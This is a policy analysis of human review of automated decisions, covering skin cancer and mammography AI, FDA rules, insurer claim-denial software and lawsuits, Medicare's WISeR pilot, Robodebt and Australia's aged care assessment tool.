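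These figures allow a rough test of whether prior review is worth its cost. Take 1,000 eligible lesions, 60 of them cancer, and suppose DERM has 95% sensitivity. It would label about 398 of them benign, including three cancers. NICE's outside assessors estimated that a human second reader would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, so the reader would catch 60% of DERM's misses, the same rate as in the earlier example. At the company's price of £17 a case, reading all 398 would cost about £6,800 and catch 1.8 cancers. That is about £3,800 per cancer, which is surely less than the harm done by a missed melanoma.

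Besides the fee, a second reading leads to more assessments. At two hospital trusts, second readers overturned 40–50% of the discharges that DERM proposed. At that rate, the reader would send another 160–200 of the 398 for further assessment to catch about two cancers. England is short of dermatologists, and people with severe psoriasis or eczema already wait behind the urgent referrals. So the delay counted in the cost rule falls mainly on patients who aren't in the cancer pathway.

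If every hospital in the country used DERM alone for the roughly 650,000 people referred each year, it would clear nearly 200,000 of them. About 1,460 of the people cleared would have cancer if DERM's sensitivity were 95%, and about 880 if it were 97%. Dermatologists would miss some of these cancers too, so it's important to compare DERM with them directly.

In March 2026, NICE nevertheless stopped treating the comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of dermatologists working from images as essential. It now classes more evidence on this as only supporting the case, because it considers the existing indirect evidence good. NICE's updated *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) lists two essential gaps: DERM's effect on workload and costs, and its accuracy in people with black or brown skin. Because the intervals are so wide, it seems safer to keep treating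 the comparison with dermatologists as essential too.

NHS England advises new sites to start with a second reader and drop the reader "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". This approach resembles Utah's phases but sets no number of cases or pass mark. According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, 25 NHS organisations use the system. The company estimates that a trust with 10,000 referrals would save about 900 dermatologist appointments by dropping the second reader.

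In June 2026 Skin Analytics introduced a version of DERM that works on a standard smartphone and is meant for places such as pharmacies, as HospiMedica's *CE-Marked Smartphone AI Enables Autonomous Skin Cancer Assessment at Point of Care* (2026) reports. NICE assessed DERM only for patients whom a general practitioner had already examined and referred. A pharmacy customer may not have been examined by a doctor beforehand, and may not see one afterwards if the result is benign.

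### MASAI: one radiologist instead of two

In Sweden two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which scans need only one reader. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1–9, and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual double reading.

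The AI arm needed 44% fewer readings, about 1.12 per scan instead of two. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that the AI arm also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0.

Screening that finds more cancers doesn't necessarily miss fewer dangerous ones, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 1.76 in the other. That is 12% fewer, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The trial was designed to show that the AI arm was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did, since the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers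 to 18% more. Sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both arms.

Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm, but that arm had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. The expert panel leans towards a real benefit because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

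MASAI is strong evidence for reducing human review, but a radiologist still read every scan. In Norwegian screening data reported in the study that describes the scoring rule, the AI version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. If radiologists had read only the scans with the top score, they would have missed about one in eight of the cancers they found. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%, so they would still have missed about one in 15. A screening service could leave only the very lowest scores unread, but MASAI didn't test that. One radiologist using AI also doesn't provide two independent readings, because a low score may lead the radiologist to look less carefully.

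### When software counts as a device

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that makes recommendations to a health professional can be exempt from needing the FDA's permission if the professional can independently review the basis for them and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, even if a doctor checks every result, or software that advises patients directly.

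The FDA loosened its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single specific recommendation generally counted as a device. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions generally remains regulated, because the clinician has too little time to check its reasoning.

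The legal test depends on whether a clinician could check the recommendation, not on whether one does. The test is difficult to apply to language models. A doctor can look up the guideline a model cites and compare it with the patient's notes. But the model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so a doctor who finds the explanation convincing has only partly checked the recommendation.

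The exemption does not cover an agent that treats patients without a clinician, even if a state has waived its own licensing law, as Utah did for Doctronic.

### Agents without a fixed task

The diabetic eye system can return a positive result, a negative one or a request for better pictures, and a trial with 900 people can test all of these. An agent that talks to patients with heart failure may receive any message and reply in countless ways. Its behaviour may also change when the developer updates the underlying model. The FDA lets manufacturers submit a plan that describes future changes and how they will test them, so they don't need a new application for each change. This suits retraining an image classifier, but it is hard to list in advance everything that might change in a language model.

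In January 2026, ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious health research, announced a programme called ADVOCATE. It aims to produce an FDA-authorised agent that cares for people with serious heart disease between appointments, including by helping to manage their medicines. A second agent would supervise the first. The approach is sensible in that no clinic could pay a cardiologist to read every exchange between the agent and its patients, day and night.

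Developers will have to measure what share of errors a supervisory agent catches, as with any other reviewer. If the supervisor and the agent it checks use similar models, they may make the same mistakes, which the supervisor will tend to miss. Combining agents can also create new errors. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research in which medical agents that rarely invented facts when working alone did so at rates approaching 14% when working in a chain, because later agents built on earlier ones' mistakes.

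Some of these errors will take a long time to appear. MASAI's researchers waited about two years after each scan to count the cancers that screening had missed, and a badly adjusted heart medicine may cause harm over months. Yet an analysis of published evaluations of AI agents, which Aránguiz Dias and colleagues also cite, found that only 5% examined how the agents behaved over time.

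## Health insurance claims: AI may approve, a clinician must deny

Several American regulators allow a health insurer's software to approve treatment that a doctor has ordered, but require a qualified person to make any decision to refuse it on medical grounds. This is nearly the opposite of how the eye and skin cancer systems work, since they act alone when they tell a patient that nothing more is needed.

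The rule matters most for prior authorisation, where an insurer must approve a treatment in advance or it won't pay. Suppose a man with severe back pain needs a steroid injection near his spine. His doctor's office sends the insurer his diagnosis, notes and scans. The insurer compares them with its criteria, which might require six weeks of physiotherapy first. It then approves the injection, asks for more documents or refuses. If it refuses for lack of "medical necessity", it is claiming that he doesn't need the injection. He can appeal, pay for it himself or live with the pain.

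Much of this work is checking documents against a list, which software can do in seconds. This saves staff time for the insurer and gives patients whose papers are in order an immediate answer. Software can also find more requests to refuse, and each refusal that isn't overturned saves the insurer the price of the treatment.

The best reason for treating approvals and refusals differently is that a refusal overrides the decision of a doctor who has examined the patient, while an approval leaves it in place. Anthropic's exemption for care that a clinician has ordered follows the same logic.

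### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In November 2023 patients and their families sued the insurer UnitedHealth over care in skilled nursing facilities, where people recover after a hospital stay. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal programme for older and some disabled people. The government pays these insurers a set amount per member, so they make more money when they spend less on care.

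UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care. Plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that the company relied on these estimates in place of doctors' judgement and stopped paying while people still needed nursing. UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson for its Optum division told Becker's that the tool is a guide for telling families and providers what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

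No court has decided who is right. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law overrides the state laws behind them, as the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) recounts. He let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealth had promised in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case therefore doesn't depend on any AI law. An insurer that promises human decisions in writing may break its contract by automating them, however accurate the software is.

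The order also cites an October 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the allegation, but other changes in policy or staffing could also have contributed to the increase.

In the same order, of 9 March 2026, the court told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, how the company evaluated and paid its care coordinators, and what its internal AI Review Board did. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code, but the documents should be more useful because the dispute is about what staff did with the predictions. UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of employees had a part in decisions to end coverage, so the question is how much they contributed.

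In May the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines for evidence and for asking to proceed as a class action. By August the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence to the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

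### What successful appeals can show

The complaint also alleges that patients won more than 90% of their appeals against these denials. That sounds like proof of a broken system, but few patients appeal. Josh Becker, the California senator who wrote SB 1120, cited figures showing that American insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed fewer than 0.2% of them, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). That is under 98,000 appeals. If patients won 90% of them, the appeals would have exposed about 88,000 wrong denials and left some 48.9 million denials unexamined. (UnitedHealth's Medicare patients may have appealed more often than this.)

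People with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, so the success rate overstates the error rate by an unknown amount. Let k be how many times likelier a wrongly refused patient is to appeal than a rightly refused one. If 90% of appeals succeed, and appeals always reach the right answer, the share of all denials that are wrong is

9 / (9 + k)

If wrong and correct denials are equally likely to be appealed, 90% of denials are wrong. If wrong denials are 10 times as likely to be appealed, the share is 47%, and if they are 100 times as likely, it is about 8%. Appeals don't always reach the right answer. A doctor may win by adding a document the insurer never had, in which case the original denial was reasonable given what was in the file.

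A better test would have independent clinicians review a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. About 400 files would be enough to estimate the error rate to within five percentage points. The low appeal rate does support requiring a clinician's review before a denial is issued, because checks that depend on appeals will rarely happen.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna already had doctors signing its denials, but in March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, from internal documents, that they had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flags pairs that don't match an approved list. A doctor then signs the refusals in bulk. The claims are for treatment that patients have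 already had, so a refusal leaves them with a bill.

California patients filed a class action against Cigna in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse the company of having its doctors deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Cigna called the suit baseless and said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

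Speed alone doesn't make these refusals wrong. If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, the test and diagnosis codes are enough to refuse the claim, and a doctor who spent ten minutes on the file would reach the same answer. A quick refusal is harder to defend if the patient's notes mention a second condition that justifies the test, because a doctor who doesn't open the notes will miss it.

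Judge Dale Drozd ruled partly for Cigna. He accepted that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, and he rejected some claims as filed too late, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Patients evidently struggle to find out which system denied their claims. A fourth plaintiff left the case on 12 August 2026, and two named plaintiffs remain, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Cigna had by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses will testify jointly for this case and a similar one in Connecticut, according to a second *Joint Stipulation* (2026). No court has yet ruled on whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

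### What the rules require of a reviewer

The federal rule for Medicare Advantage has applied since January 2024, after the UnitedHealth suit began. Reed Smith's *CMS confirms Medicare Advantage organizations may use AI in making coverage* (2024) reports that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained how the rule affects algorithms in a memo that February. Manatt's *CMS Weighs in on the Use of Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence* explains that plans may use AI to assist with decisions but must base a medical refusal on the individual patient's circumstances. The Association of American Medical Colleges quotes the memo's example of a breach, "an algorithm that determines coverage based on a larger data set" instead of the patient's own history, the physician's recommendations or clinical notes. A plan may use software to predict how long someone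 will stay in a nursing facility, but it can't stop paying based on the prediction alone. A health professional with relevant expertise must review the case before the plan refuses coverage.

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), in force since January 2025, goes further. An AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" for reasons based even partly on medical necessity. The licensed professional who decides must be competent in the clinical issues and review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. When a plan refuses, it must also give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the person responsible, who might struggle to explain the decision if they had signed thousands of refusals that day.

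SB 1120 is less clear about approvals. It reserves denials for clinicians and lets other plan staff approve. But it also requires a licensed professional to make any "determination of medical necessity", and an approval could count as one. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats this wording without resolving the ambiguity. The separate ban on denials by software would be unnecessary if software could not decide anything, so SB 1120 probably allows software to approve.

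Arizona's rule is shorter and doesn't mention AI. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to "individually review" each denial based on medical necessity. The director must use "independent medical judgment" and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation, whether it comes from a nurse or a program. An earlier version, summarised in the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2175*, banned denials by AI and treated a denial without individual review as unprofessional conduct, but legislators dropped both provisions. Another 2025 Arizona law ended the requirement that the medical director physically sign each denial, though insurers must still record who was responsible, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*.

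Other states differ mainly in how much they let software influence the decision. Washington's SB 5395 bars insurers from relying solely on AI to deny, delay or limit care, while a 2025 Texas law forbids an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". A reviewer who glances at the program's recommendation and agrees may satisfy a ban on sole reliance. The stricter Texas wording makes it harder to tell what the software may contribute, since even a summary of the patient's file can shape the decision.

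All these state laws leave gaps. California's and Arizona's cover only denials for medical necessity, so software can still refuse a claim because a form is missing or the plan excludes the treatment, which gives insurers a reason to classify refusals that way. State insurance law also generally doesn't apply to Medicare Advantage or to health plans that employers fund themselves.

The federal government could weaken the state laws further. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so insurers still have to obey the state laws unless a court blocks or Congress overrides them. Arizona's law is probably the safest, because it regulates how doctors review denials, whatever tools the insurer uses.

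### WISeR brings the model to traditional Medicare

In traditional Medicare, the government pays providers for each service and has rarely required advance approval. In January 2026, CMS began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six companies use AI to screen approval requests for selected services, including steroid injections near the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. A provider may skip the request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

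The software may approve a request without human review. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal and confirm that the request fails Medicare's criteria. Providers can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and can ask to discuss it with a clinician.

The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves on refused requests. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports that the share is up to 25% and that CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". CMS has tried to offset this incentive. A company earns nothing if a resubmission or an appeal overturns the refusal, and it gets only one payment per patient for each service, so repeated refusals raise its costs but not its income. But it still earns money from a wrong refusal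 if the doctor or patient gives up.

CMS also cuts payments to companies with poor scores for accuracy and speed, but only by 5–10%, according to records that the digital rights group EFF obtained by suing the agency. Suppose a company earns $500 for each of 1,000 justified refusals, or $500,000 in total. If it adds 200 wrong refusals that nobody overturns, and its score falls to the lowest level, the 10% cut reduces its pay to $450 per refusal, but it earns $540,000 for all 1,200. The cut leaves the company worse off only if it adds fewer than about 111 wrong refusals. CMS's stronger threats are to withhold payment altogether or end the contract.

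### The first year's figures

EFF reports that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. A high refusal rate could mean that doctors had been ordering a lot of unnecessary treatment, that their paperwork was incomplete, or that the company was wrong. No overall reversal rate seems to be public yet, so it isn't clear how many of these refusals were overturned.

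CMS requires an answer within 72 hours, but many answers took longer, and one request waited 83 days. In October EFF released a second batch of records, including warnings that CMS sent to four of the six companies. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) presents the records as evidence that government use of automated decisions needs stronger legal limits. The table follows Hanson's account in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

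| Company and state | Date of warning (2026) | CMS's complaint | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 6 February | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | 20 February | Online portal still not working after an extension | None released |
| Zyter, Arizona | 27 February | No decision letters sent to providers or patients | Blamed a compressed start and said clinical reviews were unaffected |
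| Virtix Health, Washington | 17 March | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None released |

These letters don't show what happened to individual patients. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone. The state's hospital association, whose members dislike the scheme, ran the survey, but doctors in Ohio also described patients waiting in severe pain. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington who could not walk because of back pain, waited three weeks before Virtix refused him a steroid injection, then four more before it was approved.

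Before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. The rule allows this, and approving is a sensible default when a refusal might be wrong. But Ohio patients still waited, because an approval doesn't help until it reaches the doctor. Requiring a clinician to make every refusal doesn't prevent requests from going unanswered.

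Use of the targeted services has fallen. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a research letter in which Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%, relative to their earlier levels. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that didn't need approval, which suggests that the approval requirement caused the drop. The researchers can't yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. Doctors may have stopped requesting some of it because of the paperwork, and in those cases there is no denial for a clinician to review.

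Congress has debated the scheme but has not ended it. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but the stopgap spending law, which runs until 11 December 2026, left the scheme in place.

### Wrong approvals cost money too

The insurers' best argument is that somebody has to refuse useless treatment. *Medicare Program Integrity*, by the health policy research group KFF, puts improper payments in traditional Medicare at $34.0 billion in 2026, or 7.3% of the total. That figure includes valid claims with missing paperwork, so not all of it is waste or fraud. Skin substitutes are a clearer warning, because KFF found that average spending per service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to the Financial Express article *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

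At that price, the earlier cost rule justifies having a human check approvals too. If software wrongly approves 2% of requests and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × $21,200 = $254 per request, more than enough to pay a clinician for several minutes' work. A supplier that learns what wording the software accepts could also reuse it in thousands of claims. For a $200 treatment, review would save only $2.40 on average, so the software can approve it alone.

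An approval can also leave the patient worse off. WISeR covers keyhole surgery for knee osteoarthritis, which trials have found little better than a sham operation. A patient who has the surgery accepts its risks, and perhaps part of the bill, for almost no benefit. The treating doctor has judged the operation worthwhile, but under traditional Medicare also earns a fee for doing it. A sounder rule would let software approve cheap, low-risk treatment and send expensive or invasive requests to a clinician, whether the software recommends approval or denial.

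Insurers can also fairly ask whether clinicians deny claims more accurately than software does. None of the laws described here requires insurers to measure this. If clinicians mostly sign what the software recommends, accuracy will be about the same and their review will only add cost. Experiments on rushed reviewers make this a realistic worry. EFF argues that reviewers need enough time to evaluate a request and the authority to override the software. A regulator could check for both by auditing random denials and comparing how often each reviewer disagrees with the software. It could also require reviewers to write down their reasons from the patient's file before they see the recommendation, which would make 1.2-second reviews difficult.

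CMS has proposed a "gold card" that would exempt providers with a good record from prior authorisation, according to TechTarget. Their patients would no longer wait for a decision, but Medicare would need to keep auditing a sample of their claims, since providers could change their habits once nobody checks each request.

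## Robodebt and the aged care assessment tool: Australian benefits decided by rule

Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government removed staff from the decision to tell people on welfare that they owed money for past overpayments. Such a decision can do as much harm as a health insurer's refusal of treatment, which American rules don't allow without a clinician's judgement. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations, including two about automated government decisions in general. The government was still not following those two in 2026, when a similar dispute arose over care for older people.

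### A year's income in 26 equal parts

Australian unemployment and student payments depend on how much a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed only what they had earned over the year. Robodebt compared the tax records with the income people had reported to the welfare agency, going back to the 2010–11 financial year. If the two didn't match, the software could use income averaging, which spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual income.

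Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then loses her job. She claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights, earns nothing in that time and reports this correctly. To keep the figures simple, say the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, she can earn A$100 before it falls, and she then loses 50 cents for each extra dollar. Averaging credits her with A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the software calculates that her benefit should have been lower by

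0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450

Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$5,850. She received A$6,500 and owes nothing, but the department asks for 90% of it back.

The table compares her with three other people who also earned A$26,000 in the year and claimed benefit for 13 fortnights.

| When the person earned the money | Real debt | Debt after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| All before claiming | A$0 | A$5,850 |
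| A$200 in each fortnight on benefit, correctly reported, and the rest before claiming | A$0 | A$5,200 |
| A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, unreported while on benefit | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| All while on benefit, unreported | A$6,500 | A$5,850 |

Averaging gives the right answer only for the person with a steady income. It doesn't distinguish the honest woman from someone who hid A$26,000 of earnings, and it misses A$650 that the second person owes. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University who analysed the government's data for the Commission, had warned about averaging in 2017. "They can't possibly have done that," he recalls thinking, in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

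The mismatch between the two records was still a good reason for staff to check a file. Robodebt treated it as enough to establish a debt. Systems that only select cases for checking have their own problems, but they require someone to find out whether the person owes anything.

### What staff had done before

Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand and could check people's earnings with their employers, according to the Commission's account quoted in the legal blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023). Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that the government wanted to start as many cases in a week under the new scheme as it usually had in a year. At 20,000 a week, that would be about a million a year.

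To reach that pace, the department dropped the staff checks and stopped getting payroll records from employers. Instead, it wrote to people and left them to explain the mismatch. If they didn't reply, or couldn't prove what they had earned, the software averaged their income. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes this as a reversal of the burden of proof. Someone with an alleged debt from 2010–11 needed payslips that were several years old, perhaps from a business that had since closed.

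The payslips mattered more than the staff in exposing the error. A clerk with only the annual income and the averaging formula would have found nothing wrong with the woman's A$5,850 debt, because the arithmetic was correct. The physicians who reviewed Doctronic's renewals were similarly limited, since they saw only the information that the agent had collected. A reviewer can catch this kind of error only with evidence that the system doesn't have.

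Suppose only one debt in ten was false, each false debt was for A$5,850, and a clerk with payslips caught 60% of them. Checking payslips would then have prevented an average of 0.1 × 0.6 × A$5,850 = A$351 of false debt per case. At the same error rate, even a small audit comparing 50 files with payslips would have had a 99.5% chance of finding at least one false debt.

However, the department had a weak incentive to look for false debts. Robodebt was a budget measure designed to recover money, and payments on false debts counted as recoveries.

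People could appeal their debts, and many won. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous first-stage decisions while the scheme was running. But each decision cancelled only one person's debt, and the department kept using the method on everyone else. The Commission later recommended publishing such decisions when they raise important legal points, and making sure senior officials learn of them.

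### Who was harmed, and what the government paid

Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. An opinion article by two former policymakers, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, puts the number at 433,000 people, which would make the average debt about A$4,000. In his statement as prime minister, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese refers to more than 500,000 victims.

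Cancelling a debt years later repairs very little of the harm Robodebt caused. The Commission found that the scheme made many people feel like criminals and that they were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". Mothers told the inquiry about sons who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The Commission found the scheme responsible for heartbreak and harm to the families of people who took their own lives in despair (quoted in Coade, 2023).

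The scheme was also illegal. The law bases each fortnight's benefit on that fortnight's income, and an annual average isn't evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The government conceded this in the Federal Court in late 2019, in a case about a single debt, and stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. It settled a class action in 2020 and reduced the averaged debts to zero, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recounts. The settlement included A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds. Lawyers later reopened the case using evidence from the Commission, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. The two sums come to about A$1,360 for each of the 433,000 people, before legal costs.

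### What Robodebt can show about AI agents

Robodebt used simple arithmetic and no machine learning. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Commission called it "extremely rigid", a set of coded rules that stayed the same until a person changed them. It therefore provides no evidence of how often a language model would misjudge someone's income.

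A language model might have avoided this mistake. It could read a payslip, detect that a job ended in December, and write to the employer for the missing records. The department dropped this evidence-gathering step to save money, and agents could make it much cheaper. They could do this work with little supervision as long as a person still decided whether to demand repayment.

The problem of scale does apply to agents. Robodebt is a real example of the clustered errors described earlier, and if an agent made such errors, appeals would again correct them one person at a time.

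Agents could also make errors harder to correct. Because Robodebt made the same mistake every time, lawyers who showed that income averaging was unlawful in effect disproved every debt based on it alone. An agent might misread a contract in one file and invent a payment in another, so winning the first case would not help the second person.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh apply the lesson to the United Arab Emirates, which announced in April 2026 that it wants AI agents to run half of its government services within two years. They argue that such systems force citizens to prove their innocence. This is a fair warning about how governments tend to use automation, but officials chose to reverse the burden of proof in Robodebt, and the software did not require it. A government could instead bar an agent from sending a debt notice until the agent has obtained payroll records for each fortnight.

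The Commission concluded that automation, which removed the human element from Robodebt at the outset, "was a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. This suggests that putting people back into the process would help, but only if they have the power to change the result.

### The aged care tool: assessors who can't change the result

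Since November 2025, older Australians who want subsidised care at home have been assessed with the Integrated Assessment Tool. An assessor visits, asks about health, mobility and living conditions, and enters the answers into the tool. One algorithm then sets the level of funding, and another sets how soon the person gets it. The assessor can't replace the result, even if they think it is wrong. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based, so it isn't machine learning either.

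Officially, a person still makes the decision. In internal notes in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), officials explain that "assessment delegates" decide the funding level, but the law requires them to follow criteria and methods set out in the rules. The assessor looks at each case before the decision takes effect, which resembles prior review. Under the cost rule, though, the catch rate is zero, because an assessor who spots an error can't do anything about it.

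HelloCare (2026) reports that the department's early guidance promised assessors an override. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate hearing the decision to remove the override came before the 2024–25 budget.

HelloCare counted 989 requests for review between November and mid-June, about nine times the monthly rate in 2024–25, when there were 170 in the whole year. The technology news site iTnews reported that many came from people whose health had worsened and who then received a lower level of support.

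These requests don't give an error rate, for the same reasons that insurance appeals don't. The industry website Aged Care Guide reports the outcomes of 541 requests. Reviewers upheld the original decision in 92 and changed it or set it aside in 132, so applicants won 59% of the cases in which reviewers ruled on the decision itself. Another 215 people withdrew, and 102 had no legal standing to ask. Successful requests made up 24% of all 541.

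A low priority can be as harmful as a low level of funding. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a complaint to the Ombudsman from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease, who was facing a wait of ten to eleven months. Someone whose condition changes quickly may need different care by the time it arrives. In June the government introduced rules giving priority to people with motor neurone disease, according to Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). This fixes the problem for one diagnosis, but the rules would have to be extended to cover other fast-moving illnesses.

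### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began looking into the tool in April 2026 and published his report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he also found that the department had not followed the Robodebt Commission's two recommendations on automated decisions. The first is for agencies to give people a clear route to review, explain the process in plain language, and publish their business rules and algorithms so independent experts can examine them. The second is for a body that can monitor and audit automated decisions.

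The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". People usually make that complaint about machine learning, where developers may not know why a model produced a given answer. This tool uses set rules, which the department could have published from the start. Anyone with a person's answers should then have been able to work out the result. The department released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report. The Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce real assessments.

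The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of its questions in 2023, and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had helped the department adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. In any case, trials of the questions show only whether assessors can use them. Checking whether the funding levels are right would require comparing the results with clinicians' independent judgement, or following people up to see whether they could cope at home.

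The Ombudsman also didn't test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong, so his report is strong evidence of poor administration but much weaker evidence about the tool's accuracy. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* reports that he also found the department hadn't checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. That somewhat weakens the case for trusting assessors over the algorithm.

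### Would an override help?

The department argues that results should be fixed because money for aged care is limited and people with the same needs should get the same support. If assessors can change results, someone with a persuasive daughter may get more than an equally frail neighbour who lives alone and doesn't like to complain. Every increase also uses money that could have gone to someone else. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help in mid-2026.

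Whether an override makes decisions more accurate depends on how often the tool is wrong. Let p be the share of its results that are wrong. Suppose assessors correct a share q of those, but also change a share w of the right results to wrong ones. The override reduces the number of errors if

p × q > (1 − p) × w

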